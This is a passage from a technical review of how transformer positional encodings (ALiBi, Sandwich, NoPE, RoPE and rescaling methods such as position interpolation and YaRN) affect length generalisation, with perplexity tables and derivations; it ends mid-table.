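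The empirical field explains ALiBi's results less well than those of hard windows. Every ALiBi variant needed more than the last 512 tokens to account for 99% of the influence. The steepest needed 768, and its perplexity stopped changing at 1,024. The others needed 2,048, and their perplexity settled at about that length. But the others include both ordinary ALiBi, whose perplexity rose by 7%, and the shallow variant, whose perplexity rose 17-fold. Since the test text was also 2,048 tokens long, their true fields may have been larger and may have differed. Retraining was also a less complete fix for ALiBi. Chi and colleagues retrained the 64-times-shallower variant on 2,048 tokens and called the result stable, but its ArXiv perplexity still rose from 4.4 at 2,048 tokens to 6.2 at 4,096.

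They also concluded that ordinary ALiBi does not really extrapolate, because its perplexity increased past the training length, from 5.57 to 5.95 on ArXiv and from 19.0 to 19.7 on web pages. Press and colleagues had reported falling perplexities, but their averages included the hard early tokens, whose share shrinks as texts get longer. Press and colleagues attribute most of ALiBi's advantage over the sinusoidal encoding to its better handling of early tokens. *Wavelet-Based Positional Representation for Long Context* (Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) scored every token of undivided Wikipedia texts, and the perplexity of an ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens likewise fell, from 19.69 at that length to 18.41 at 2,512. When the targets are held fixed, perplexity rises slightly instead, as it did in Press and colleagues' own control with a recomputed window.

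The soft window makes it possible to generate with a smaller KV cache. Because perplexity stops changing at about 2,048 tokens, Chi and colleagues kept only 2,048 cache entries and deleted the oldest at each step. Up to 16,384 tokens, ArXiv perplexity was 5.59, compared with 5.58 with the full cache. This imposed window is the same procedure that broke Llama-2, but here it changes almost nothing, because even the ALiBi head with the shallowest slope reduces the exponential for a token 2,048 places back to 0.03% of its value.

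ALiBi's usual mix of slopes did much better at 8,192 tokens than any single slope (5.95, against 7.08 for the best single slope). To find out why, Oka and colleagues ran an eight-head ALiBi model, trained on 512-token sequences, on a text of 1,012 tokens and marked every attention weight of at least 0.001. Each head's marked weights covered a band of recent tokens, and heads with smaller slopes had wider bands. ALiBi therefore works like several windows at once, with narrow ones for nearby words and wide ones for broader context. The drawback, they noted, is that the model cannot keep attending to an important token once it is far away.

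### Sandwich

Chi and colleagues then designed an encoding, Sandwich, whose penalty grows more and more slowly with distance. They started from the original sinusoidal vectors and took the dot product of the vectors for two positions, which depends only on the distance d between them. The bias they add to the logit is

$$b_h(d) = \frac{1}{h}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos\!\left(\frac{d}{10000^{\,i/64}}\right) - 64\right),$$

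where h is a constant that differs from head to head and runs up to 8. The bias is zero at distance zero. For h = 8 it closely follows −0.825 ln(1 + d) − 0.8, so moving a token from 1,000 to 4,000 places back cuts its exponential by a factor of about 3. In ALiBi's shallowest head, the same move cuts it by a factor of about 120,000. On ArXiv, Sandwich's perplexity improved from 5.27 at 512 tokens to 5.02 at 2,048 and was back at 5.28 at 8,192. On web pages it was slightly worse than ALiBi from 4,096 tokens on.

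A model is safe on longer texts if the training length covers its empirical field, but some models, including Sandwich, are stable without that coverage. Only about 60% of the influence on Sandwich's predictions came from the last 512 tokens, so its empirical field was much larger than the 512-token training length, yet it did not collapse. The T5 bias and KERPLE, the same group's earlier encoding with a learned logarithmic penalty, had similar fields and also improved at first on longer texts. Chi and colleagues suggest that because these encodings treat all distant tokens nearly alike, the model learns within 512 tokens to average over them, and can go on averaging over more.

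### How much distant information survives

These experiments show that text from beyond the training length can disturb a model's predictions, but not that the model can use that text. Guangxuan Xiao, the first author of the streaming experiments on Llama-2, argued in 2025 that stacked windows pass on very little of it. According to MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the effective reach is proportional to W and does not grow with the number of layers.

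*LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation, assuming that every token spreads its attention evenly over its window. If we ignore for now that each layer adds its output to the vector it received, one layer carries information over a random hop of 0 to W − 1 tokens, and R layers carry it over the sum of R such hops. The sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29W√R. Xiao's estimate of the effective range is twice that, 0.58W√R. For 12 layers and a window of 100, this is about 200 tokens, compared with a theoretical field of 1,200.

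This part of the argument shows that information from any one token ends up mixed with that of hundreds of others, but it does not show that the reach is short. The average hop is (W − 1)/2 tokens, so the bell curve is centred R(W − 1)/2 tokens back, at 594 in the example, and the 200 tokens describe only its width. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) compares stacked windows with deep networks for images, where the effective field is also a small part of the theoretical one. But image filters usually extend equally in all directions, so their hops cancel on average, whereas the hops of a causal window add up because it extends only backwards.

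The stronger part of the argument brings back the vector that each layer receives. Suppose a layer's output consists of a share ρ of the old vector and a share 1 − ρ of new material from attention. Deng and colleagues take ρ to be between 0.9 and 0.99 in trained models. Information from d tokens back needs at least d/W hops, and each hop multiplies it by 1 − ρ, so its influence is at most

$$P(d) \le C\,(1-\rho)^{d/W} .$$

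If C is 1, the bound falls to 1% at a distance of W ln(100)/ln(1/(1 − ρ)). That is about 1.5W for ρ = 0.95 and 2W for ρ = 0.9. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025), which works through Xiao's argument, uses ρ = 0.9. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

C depends on depth, however, because two hops can take place in any two layers. That gives 66 possible pairs in a 12-layer model and 1,128 in a 48-layer one, so a deeper stack passes on more information. The assumption of even attention matters too, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token passes on that token's information with little blurring.

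For the 12-layer model with a window of 160, the theoretical receptive field is 1,920 tokens, Xiao's estimate is 240 to 320, and the measured field was 1,024. If Xiao's estimate were right for this model, its predictions would hardly have depended on anything beyond its training length of 512 tokens, and its perplexity would not have risen tenfold. The estimate is better read as a rough guide to how quickly a token's influence fades with distance than as a limit on how far that influence reaches.

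Retrieval tests give results closer to Xiao's figure. DeLise and Cromelin imposed a 512-token window on five trained models, gave them a secret code followed by filler text, and then asked for the code. They scored four possible answers, so chance was 25%. Ten tokens after the code had left the window, Mistral 7B chose correctly in 89% of trials, Meta's Muse Glimmer in 96%, and Llama 3.1 in 56%, while two Qwen models were near chance. Mistral and Glimmer were both designed with sliding windows, but the five models differ in too many ways to show that this caused the higher scores.

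In a harder version, a phrase early in the text specified which later item would be the code, and the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the window. With less than a window of filler between the phrase and the code, Glimmer averaged 95% and Mistral 54%. With a longer gap, they averaged 63% and 40%. So information can remain usable after the tokens it came from leave the window. But even the most distant code was only 767 tokens back, or 1.5 windows, and picking one of four answers requires much less information than writing the code out. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) tested Mistral 7B with its own window of 4,096 tokens and found that retrieval stopped working between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens back, or about one window, even though the model's theoretical receptive field is about 131,000 tokens.

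## 2023 onwards: relative encodings on tasks with exact answers

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 measured perplexity, which can stay low as long as a model predicts most words from the few before them. For a stricter test, researchers trained small models on short problems with one correct answer, such as copying a list of words, adding two numbers or sorting. They then tested the models on longer problems and accepted an answer only if every token was right. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, gives a correct 40-token answer 67% of the time. At 95% per token, it does so 13% of the time. If those per-token percentages were the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, its perplexity would be 1.01 at 99% and 1.05 at 95%.

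These tasks also require distant tokens. When a model copies a list of n words, each word it needs is about n tokens back, so a model that used only the last few tokens would fail. A 40-word list requires copying from about 40 tokens back, which a model trained on lists of up to 20 words has never had to do.

### Five encodings on ten tasks

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared the sinusoidal encoding, the T5 bias, ALiBi, RoPE and no positional encoding (NoPE). For each task and encoding, they trained a 12-layer model of about 107 million parameters from scratch with three random seeds. The ten tasks included copying, reversing, addition, sorting and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. For most tasks, they trained on problems with up to 20 items and tested on problems with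 up to 40.

Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the lengths they had trained on. On longer problems, NoPE had the best average rank, and the T5 bias ranked best among the explicit encodings. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and RoPE only slightly above the sinusoidal encoding. The T5 bias thus beat ALiBi on this stricter test, although ALiBi had been more stable on perplexity. Average ranks do not show how large the differences were.

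Kazemnejad and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention patterns of models that wrote out the intermediate steps of an addition. Models with NoPE and the T5 bias attended to both nearby and distant tokens. ALiBi models attended mostly to recent tokens, while RoPE and sinusoidal models spread their attention more evenly. They argued that ordinary text contains many short-range dependencies, so ALiBi's preference for recent tokens makes its length generalisation look better than it is.

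They also trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on program code, with a training length of 1,024 tokens. They scored at most the last 200 tokens of each file and varied how much preceding code the model received. These are the perplexities for files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens:

| Encoding | 1,024 tokens | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 2.61 | 3.32 | 156 | 507 | 675 | 760 |
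| ALiBi | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.68 | 13.8 | 150 |
| NoPE | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 3.84 | 41.2 | 536 |

NoPE and ALiBi worked at longer lengths than RoPE, but both failed before twice the training length. ALiBi's failure conflicts with the results of Press and colleagues, whose ALiBi model of the same size and training length performed well up to 10,000 tokens. The two teams trained on different kinds of text, but neither tested whether that caused the difference. Fine-tuning the code models on the exact-answer tasks did not reveal differences between the encodings, because the problems were much shorter than 1,024 tokens. The ranking favouring NoPE therefore comes only from the smaller models, although Gelberg and colleagues later removed the encodings from large pretrained models.

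### How a model can count without an encoding

NoPE succeeds without a positional encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that such a model can recover every token's absolute position with one attention layer and the feedforward network after it.

Suppose that every text begins with the same special start token, and that one head gives every token the same key. All logits are then equal, so the token at position t gives each of the t tokens up to and including itself a weight of 1/t. If the start token has a value of 1 and all others have 0, the head's output is

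$$z_t = \frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}.$$

The output at position t is 1/t, so it is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.01 at position 100. The feedforward network can convert 1/t into t, and later layers can use t to compute distances. If the query at position i contains (1, −i) and the key at position j contains (j, 1), their dot product adds j − i to the logit, which is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1.

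The theorem requires the start token to differ from the others, so it is compatible with Gelberg and colleagues' result that NoPE gives identical outputs when a text repeats a single token. The signal, 1/t, also becomes faint in long texts, changing by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. Past the training length L, 1/t falls below every value on which the feedforward network trained.

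The construction also works with RoPE. If a head's queries are all zero, rotating them changes nothing, so its logits are all zero and it attends evenly. A model with a relative encoding can therefore still compute absolute positions and depend on them. Imposing a window would disrupt such a head, because its output drops from about 1/W to zero once the start token leaves the window. The theorem does not show that trained models count this way, although Han and colleagues did find position signals in the first tokens of Llama-2. In trained NoPE models, Kazemnejad and colleagues found attention patterns closest to those of the T5 bias, which suggests that the models had learned something like a relative encoding.

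### From a solution that exists to one that training finds

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Even if training finds a rule that works on short texts, the rule might fail on longer ones if the model can't use the encoding of positions or distances it didn't see in training.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connects the existence of a solution with whether an idealised learner finds it. The learner sees the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce these outputs and accept inputs up to length n, it picks one that is nearly the simplest. The measure of simplicity penalises layers, heads, large weights and strong interactions between positions, including pairs too far apart to occur together in training.

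Huang and colleagues proved that, for large enough n, the chosen transformer is correct up to length n if a single algorithm solves the task at every length and uses no positional information except labels that repeat in a fixed cycle and distances up to a fixed limit. The result covers learned absolute encodings and NoPE, but not RoPE or ALiBi. It doesn't specify how large n must be, and ordinary training does not search through all transformers for the simplest. Unlike standard transformers, theirs also multiply the attention logits by the logarithm of the input length, which keeps attention from spreading too thinly over long inputs.

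### What one attention head learns

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (July 2026), Singh, Mishra and Raut studied what a model with one layer and one attention head, which is small enough to analyse, learns in training. The input was a sequence of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the model had to return the token K places before the last one, where K was fixed. They trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 48.

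With K = 1, a head with RoPE had an accuracy of 1.00 at 12 tokens and 0.83 at 48. With a learned absolute encoding, accuracy was 1.00 on the training lengths but about 0.07 beyond them, close to the 0.05 expected from guessing.

The absolute encoding fails because indices that never occur in training get no updates from the task, so their vectors either stay random or shrink towards zero, depending on the training settings. The head learns to attend to particular positions within the training range. With K = 2 and strong weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), its preferred position averaged 12.7. The right answer is at position 13 in a 16-token sequence but at position 45 in a 48-token sequence, with positions counted from zero. Reusing the last trained vector, interpolating between vectors or rescaling the indices left accuracy at chance.

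*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) addresses the same cause by giving short training sequences randomised position indices, so that the model also trains on high indices. On one task, a model trained this way on sequences of up to 40 tokens reached high accuracy on lengths of 41 to 500. It did so much sooner than a model with an ordinary relative encoding trained on lengths up to 500, because the shorter sequences allowed 168 training steps per second instead of 22.

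RoPE has no table of positions to leave untrained. Singh and colleagues found that the keys of all tokens shared a common direction, and that the queries shared a direction that was approximately the same one turned through the angle for K tokens. RoPE therefore brings query and key into line at distance K. Averaged over the tokens' content, the logit at distance d is proportional to

$$g(d-K) = \sum_r p_r \cos\big((d-K)\,\theta_r\big),$$

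where p_r is the share of the common direction that lies in the r-th pair of coordinates and θ_r is the speed at which RoPE rotates that pair. At d = K every cosine equals 1, so no other distance can score higher, including distances that never occurred in training. The formula doesn't contain the sequence length, so the rule "attend two tokens back" carries over. In every test, the most attended token was the correct one.

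RoPE alone does not guarantee this, as they showed by removing the softmax and using the raw scores as weights. The table gives accuracy with K = 2, where "coordinates" means the size of the query and key vectors:

| RoPE head | 16 tokens (seen in training) | 32 tokens | 48 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 coordinates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 coordinates | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 64 coordinates, no softmax | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

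Without the softmax, the logits still depended only on distance, but the trained weights fitted the distances covered in training and gave arbitrary scores to the rest. So even when the encoding can support a general rule, training may not find it. Singh and colleagues proved that the aligned directions produce the right rule, but did not explain why training with a softmax leads to them.

Even with the right rule, attention weakens as the sequence grows, because each additional token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator. The weight on the correct token is

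$$a(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r},$$

where n is the sequence length and r̄ is the average exponential of the other tokens, as a fraction of the correct token's. For K = 2, the measured weight fell from 0.83 at 16 tokens to 0.69 at 48. Their fitted version of the curve, extended to 4,096 tokens, gives about 0.035. That goes far beyond the data, but it shows how a head could keep favouring the right token and still pass on little of its content. A sliding window would stop this decline, because the softmax would never cover more than W tokens.

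This dilution is gradual, so it cannot by itself explain LLaMA's collapse at twice its training length.

The comparison with other relative encodings seems to contradict the findings of Kazemnejad and colleagues. At K = 2, ALiBi's accuracy was 0.11 to 0.13, because its penalty always favours the nearest token. The T5 bias's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on longer sequences, while RoPE's stayed at 1.00. The findings probably differ because the answer here is always K tokens back, which suits a rule based on distance. In copying or addition, the relevant tokens move further away as the problem grows, so a rule learned for one distance is wrong for longer problems.

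### Nine encodings and a theory based on counting

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared encodings on a wider range of tasks and found that no single encoding did best across them. They trained models of three sizes with nine encodings, using five random seeds for each of the 27 configurations. The encodings were NoPE with and without a start token, the sinusoidal encoding, RoPE, a rescaled version of RoPE, ALiBi, the T5 bias and two others based on distance. Problem sizes ranged from 8 to 32 in training and went up to 256 in testing. A configuration succeeded if at least one of its five models scored 90% or more at every problem size, after correcting for guessing.

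| Task | Encoding that generalised |
|---|---|
| Return the symbol at a given index among the first 20 | Sinusoidal |
| Find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol after it | Relative encodings (5 of 27 configurations) |
| List the brackets that may come next, with any depth of nesting | NoPE with a start token (1 of 27) |

The pattern makes sense because the first task requires an absolute index. The second requires linking each symbol to its immediate neighbour, which is at distance 1 in a text of any length, and the third requires only counting.

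The bracket task also gives the clearest example of a program in C-RASP, a small programming language that other researchers designed to describe what transformers can compute. C-RASP programs can move information between positions only by counting how many tokens so far have some property. An attention head can do this by attending evenly to all tokens so far, which makes its output the fraction with that property. With one type of bracket, a string is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end, so comparing the two fractions is enough at any length. Any C-RASP program can be turned into a transformer without a positional encoding, so writing a program for a task proves that such a transformer can solve it.

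Altabaa and colleagues used C-RASP to predict that tasks with a C-RASP program would be easy and all others hard. This prediction matched the length-generalisation results on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any of the six other theories they tested, but its three errors were of two kinds.

One wrong prediction was for the task of finding an earlier occurrence. No C-RASP program solves it, because the token that matters depends on the current symbol and attention in C-RASP can't vary with content. Attention in real transformers can, and some of the trained models solved the task up to size 256.

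The other two errors were on bracket tasks with nesting limited to four levels, one with a single type of bracket and one with two. C-RASP programs exist for both, and models learned both tasks when they were trained and tested on the same size. None of the 27 configurations kept working up to size 256, so a general solution existed but training did not find it. The runs used only 8,192 examples and 1,120 training steps, so longer training might have succeeded.

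Some predictions may also have been right for the wrong reason. C-RASP has no program for deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, and every model failed at this task. But in a separate experiment, models failed even on their own training examples, scoring 50% to 59% on strings of eight bits, which a model could have memorised. Altabaa and colleagues therefore attribute the failure mainly to training. In another task, models had to decide whether a list of links contained a particular link. They failed when trained only on the final answer. When the query came first and every link had its own label, one configuration with a relative encoding generalised to lists eight times longer than any in training.

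## 2023: RoPE at unseen distances, and rescaling positions to avoid them

The exact-answer tests compared encodings in small models trained from scratch. Developers cannot easily swap the encoding in a large pretrained model, and by 2023 that encoding was usually RoPE. Researchers therefore tried changing RoPE's rotation speed after training, so that long texts would produce only angles within the range used in training.

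### Angles that never occurred in training

In a Llama-2 head, RoPE rotates 64 pairs of coordinates. With the usual base of 10,000, the fastest pair makes 652 full turns over a training text of 4,096 tokens. At a distance of 8,000 tokens, its angle is nearly the same as at many shorter distances that occurred in training.

The slower pairs do not have this advantage. The 46th pair completes a turn in about 4,080 tokens, just inside the training length, but the 47th needs about 4,710, so the 18 pairs from the 47th to the 64th never complete a turn in training. The slowest turns only 27 degrees in a training text but reaches 54 degrees at 8,192 tokens.

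Suppose the query matches one key exactly in the slowest pair (φ = 0 in the RoPE formula) and is badly out of line with another (φ = −100 degrees). If all the vectors have length 1, the pair adds these amounts to the logits:

| Distance | Angle turned | Matching key | Non-matching key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| 4,096 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 54° | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 16,384 | 108° | −0.32 | 0.99 |

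Throughout the training range, the matching key scores higher than a non-matching one at the same distance, so the model can learn to rely on this pair. By 8,192 tokens, the non-matching key scores higher.

A real logit adds up 64 such terms, and the sum can behave much worse. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted RoPE's formula to random points at distances up to 2,048 tokens, the training length of the first LLaMA. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but exceeded 8,000 outside it, and almost every set of random points gave a similar result. Large positive and negative terms can cancel within the training range and stop cancelling past it. A trained model does not fit random points, so the experiment shows only that RoPE allows such large values, and LLaMA's logits may behave differently.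 In August 2023, Han and colleagues presented a theorem about logits that grow with length.

Chen and colleagues also observed that a LLaMA model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900. The model had seen distances of 100 in training, but the softmax also covers tokens up to 3,000 positions back, and the logits at distances it had not seen affect every attention weight.

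Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, tested whether the slow pairs cause the failure. In Llama-2 models fine-tuned with different bases, the contribution of the 46 faster pairs to the attention score stayed fairly stable at long distances, while that of the 18 slowest varied widely. They then deleted those 18 pairs from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and fine-tuned it on 4,096-token texts. The resulting model worked beyond 20,000 tokens, much further than one fine-tuned with all its pairs.

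### Heads for position and heads for meaning

Deleting the slow pairs harms trained models, because they use those pairs heavily. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined Gemma 7B, a Google model with 128 pairs per head. A pair's contribution to a logit is at most the length of its part of the query times the length of its part of the key, so they measured those lengths. On average, the slowest pairs had by far the largest lengths in every layer. The fast pairs had large lengths mainly in a few heads of the first and last layers.

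Those heads attend by position, regardless of meaning. One head in the first layer always attends to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues showed that RoPE makes this possible by aligning the query and key at distance 1, much as Singh and colleagues later found in their one-head model. At distance 2, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions is already 57 degrees out of alignment, so the score drops sharply. A head without positional encoding cannot do this, because it gives repeated tokens identical scores.

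Slow pairs suit heads that match tokens by meaning. Over 1,000 tokens, Llama-2's slowest pair turns by less than 7 degrees, so a matching word gets almost the same score wherever it is in that range. Some heads use both meaning and position. In Gemma, one head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the first token of the text. Barbero and colleagues believe that fast pairs detect the apostrophe's position and slow pairs handle the fallback to the first token.

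They also proved that a head with a single rotating pair cannot keep attending reliably to a chosen token in a long enough text. They therefore tried leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated, which they call p-RoPE. In 2-billion-parameter models trained on 8,000-token texts, p-RoPE lowered perplexity on Wikipedia slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441, and hardly changed it on a second dataset. Without any rotation, perplexity on Wikipedia was 4.859. They did not test texts longer than the training length, where they expected p-RoPE to help most.

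*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) proposes that models favour particular pairs because training selects the rotation speeds that match the distances at which words depend on each other in the training data.

### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues proposed slowing every pair by the same factor. If L′ is the new length and f = L′/L, position interpolation replaces each rotation speed θ_r with

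$$\theta'_r = \frac{\theta_r}{f} .$$

This is the same as dividing every position by f. Extending Llama-2 from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens requires f = 8. No pair then turns further than it did in training, and the slowest pair again reaches only 27 degrees at the end of the text.

Rescaling makes the fast pairs less precise. The fastest pair now turns 7 degrees per token instead of 57, so the angle a head learned to associate with the previous token now matches the token eight positions back. The previous token is at a rescaled distance of 1/8, which never occurred in training because all distances were whole numbers. The model has to relearn nearby distances, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their rescaled models on long texts.

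They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning that left the positions alone. These are perplexities on books for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned on 8,192 tokens, positions unchanged | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 | – |
| Interpolated and fine-tuned to 8,192 | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 | – |
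| Interpolated and fine-tuned to 32,768 | 7.23 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 6.77 |

The model with unchanged positions was trained for 10,000 steps, ten times as many as the interpolated models, but still predicted worse on longer texts. On the passkey test, it could find passkeys only up to 2,560 tokens back, while the interpolated models could find them across their full target length, up to 32,768 tokens, after 200 steps. The threshold for success was low, since a distance counted if the model found at least 20% of passkeys there and at every shorter distance. Later tests showed that rescaled models often don't use distant text.

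Rescaling worked poorly without fine-tuning. Interpolation alone gave a perplexity of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. This was much better than the original model, which collapsed at those lengths, but far worse than the 7.2 it scored on short texts. Position interpolation is therefore mainly a way to reduce the training needed to extend the context.

Performance on short tasks declined as the stretch increased. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% in the model extended to 8,192 tokens and to 64.7% in the one extended to 32,768. Performance fell less on most other tasks. Chen and colleagues suggested that BoolQ may depend on close attention to word order, which would fit the loss of precision in the fast pairs.

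Interpolation can help on long texts only if the distances between related tokens grow with the length of the text. If the relevant sentence tends to be twice as far away in a text twice as long, halving the rotation speeds gives it an angle the model saw in training. But a dependency that always spans three tokens then gets half the angle it had in training. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* found that natural language looks roughly similar at different scales of distance, which may be why interpolation works as well as it does.

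### NTK-aware scaling and YaRN

The next methods tried to keep the fast pairs intact. In June 2023 a Reddit user called bloc97 posted NTK-aware scaling, named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to this theory, networks have trouble learning fine detail when their inputs contain no rapidly varying components, and position interpolation slows down exactly those components. NTK-aware scaling keeps RoPE's formula and raises its base from b to

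$$b' = b\, f^{\,d_k/(d_k-2)} .$$

For Llama-2 with f = 8, the base rises from 10,000 to about 82,700. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest rotates 8 times more slowly, and the others slow by factors in between.

NTK-aware scaling doesn't slow some of the slow pairs enough. The 55th pair turns 99 degrees in 4,096 tokens. The scaling slows it by a factor of 5.9, but the text is eight times as long, so the pair turns 133 degrees.

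Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, described a method called NTK-by-parts that treats each pair according to the number of turns it makes in training, n_r = Lθ_r/2π. For LLaMA models, they recommended leaving pairs with more than 32 turns alone and slowing those with less than one turn by the full factor f. In between, the new speed is a blend:

$$\theta'_r = \left(\gamma_r + \frac{1-\gamma_r}{f}\right)\theta_r, \qquad \gamma_r = \frac{n_r - 1}{31} .$$

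This table shows how much each method slows five of Llama-2's 64 pairs when f is 8:

| Pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 652 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 155 | 8 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 32 | 7.5 | 8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 55 | 0.27 | 8 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.08 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

YaRN combines NTK-by-parts with sharper attention. It multiplies every attention logit by (1 + 0.1 ln f)², which is about 1.46 for f = 8. Peng and colleagues found this formula by trying different multipliers on four sizes of LLaMA and choosing those with the lowest perplexity.

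They then extended the context window of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with each method and measured perplexity on ten long mathematical documents. The original model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method (f = 16) | 2,048, no fine-tuning | 32,768, no fine-tuning | 2,048, after 400 steps | 32,768, after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
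| NTK-aware | 5.23 | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 6.04 | over 10 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

Without fine-tuning, YaRN was the only method that still worked at 32,768 tokens. It differs from NTK-by-parts only in its sharper attention, so the sharpening explains why it did better. After fine-tuning, the two methods performed nearly equally. The fine-tuned NTK-aware model scored 3.21 at 16,384 tokens but 8.49 at 32,768, as expected if some of its pairs turn too far.

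With YaRN, models still fail, but at a greater length. A Llama-2 model with f = 16 had a perplexity of 2.42 at about 65,000 tokens and more than 10 at 131,000. With f = 32 and a little more fine-tuning, still on texts of about 65,000 tokens, perplexity at 131,000 was 2.37, and the model found over 99% of passkeys up to that length. The model therefore worked at twice its fine-tuning length, but only because the developers had chosen f for that length in advance.

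A fixed f also changes how the model handles short texts. Dynamic scaling avoids this by keeping f at 1 up to length L and setting it to the current length divided by L beyond that. Each change in f changes the rotation of all earlier keys, so the KV cache has to store keys before rotation.

Later comparisons found weaknesses in YaRN. *MrRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that YaRN had noticeably higher perplexity in the first half of the extended range, for example 6.02 against 5.72 at 4,000 tokens in a Llama-2 model. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model fine-tuned with YaRN averaged 59.3% accuracy on texts longer than its fine-tuning texts, and 72.7% when the fine-tuning used randomised positions.

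YaRN also doesn't fix every cause of failure. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) extended three versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 128,000 tokens, one with YaRN, one with a faster-rotating encoding called RoPE-ID, and one with both. The version with both scored best at every length, which suggests that the two methods fix different problems.

### Choosing the base

Meta raised the base to 1,000,000 for its programming model, Code Llama, and trained it on 16,000-token texts. To test the effect of changing the base, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 models for 1,000 steps on texts of the original length, 4,096 tokens, using bases from 500 to over 1,000,000. They then measured perplexity up to 100,000 tokens. The standard base of 10,000 gave the worst results on long texts. Larger and smaller bases both did better, for different reasons.

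A larger base slows the pairs down, as NTK-aware scaling does. The 46 faster pairs have already met every angle in training, so Liu and colleagues reasoned that they can adapt to slower rotation. The other 18 are reliable only at angles they have met before. The usable length should therefore end at about

$$2\pi\, \beta^{\,92/128}$$

tokens, where β is the new base and 92 is the number of coordinates in the 46 faster pairs. For a base of 1,000,000 this gives about 129,000 tokens. Perplexity stayed low up to roughly the predicted lengths and then rose steeply.

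A smaller base speeds the pairs up. With a base of 500, even the slowest pair completes a turn in about 2,850 tokens, so every pair meets every angle in training, and longer texts contain no new ones. Perplexity then gets worse gradually, with no sharp limit. These are the results on books after fine-tuning on 16,000-token texts:

| Base | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
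| 1,000,000 | 7.07 | 76.82 | 1,756 | 4,915 |
| 500 | 9.49 | 12.41 | 23.99 | 51.28 |
| 500, with log-scaled attention | 9.13 | 10.01 | 12.07 | 19.07 |

The small base did worse on other tests. On a topic-retrieval task with texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model with a base of 500 scored zero, whether it had trained on texts of 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. With a base of 1,000,000, it scored 34% and 41%, respectively. The small base also lowered scores on short tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model fine-tuned on 4,096-token texts scored 38.7% with a base of 500 and 46.3% with a base of 1,000,000, compared with 46.8% for the original model.

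Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, explained why. They asked how much higher a key that resembles the query scores, on average, than a random key at the same distance d. If the coordinates are independent and equally variable, the advantage is proportional to

$$B(d) = \sum_{r=1}^{d_k/2} \cos(d\,\theta_r) .$$

When d is zero, every cosine is 1. As d grows, the cosines of the fast pairs soon roughly cancel out, so the sum B stays positive only while the slow pairs have turned less than a quarter of a circle. Llama-2's slowest pair turns that far after about 13,600 tokens with a base of 10,000, but after only about 710 with a base of 500. Once B is negative, random tokens score higher than relevant ones.

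Men and colleagues calculated the smallest base that keeps B from going negative up to a given length:

| Length | 4,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
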